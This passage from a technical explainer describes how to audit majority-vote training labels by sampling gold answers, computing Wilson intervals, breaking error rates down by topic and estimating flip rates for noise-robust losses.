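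The most direct way to find systematic errors is to obtain correct answers for a random sample of the prompts. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts whose votes passed the threshold, checks 200 of them, and finds that 30 majorities are wrong. The estimated error rate is 15%. Since another sample would give a somewhat different figure, the developer also needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well even for small samples:

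$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.15$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 10.7% to 20.6%, so between about 1,070 and 2,060 of the 10,000 majorities are probably wrong.

That figure may hide a topic on which the labels are useless. Suppose the same 200 prompts break down as follows.

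| Topic | Checked | Wrong majorities | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 90 | 5 | 6% | 2–12% |
| Word problems | 60 | 6 | 10% | 5–20% |
| Geometry | 30 | 5 | 17% | 7–34% |
| Probability | 20 | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
| All | 200 | 30 | 15% | 11–21% |

Probability prompts make up a tenth of the sample but nearly half of the errors, possibly because the model's answers share a misconception. Removing these prompts lowers the error rate to 9%. A stricter vote threshold might not have the same effect.

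A small sample can make a topic look better or worse than it is. Ten correct majorities out of ten are compatible with a true error rate of up to 28%. If a developer splits 200 prompts into 20 topics of ten, each with a true error rate of 15%, one topic will on average show four or more errors by chance. A topic that looks bad is therefore worth sampling again before the developer discards it.

An audit can also supply the flip rate that noise-robust losses need, but this requires checking the rejected responses too. If the rejected response is correct in 12 of the 30 prompts with a wrong majority, the flip rate is 12 out of 200, or 6%. In the other 18 pairs both responses are wrong, which the corrected loss does not account for. Using one rate for every topic would also bring back the original problem, since nearly all the flips could be on probability prompts.

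Gold labels can also be used directly in training, which improved results for Prasad and colleagues. The developer should keep the audit prompts separate from the training prompts, because a model trained on the correct answers to the audit prompts will probably do better on them than on the rest. If the policy draws new samples after each round, the developer should repeat the audit each time, since the majority may have changed. Even in a careful audit, ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key can make a sound majority look mistaken.
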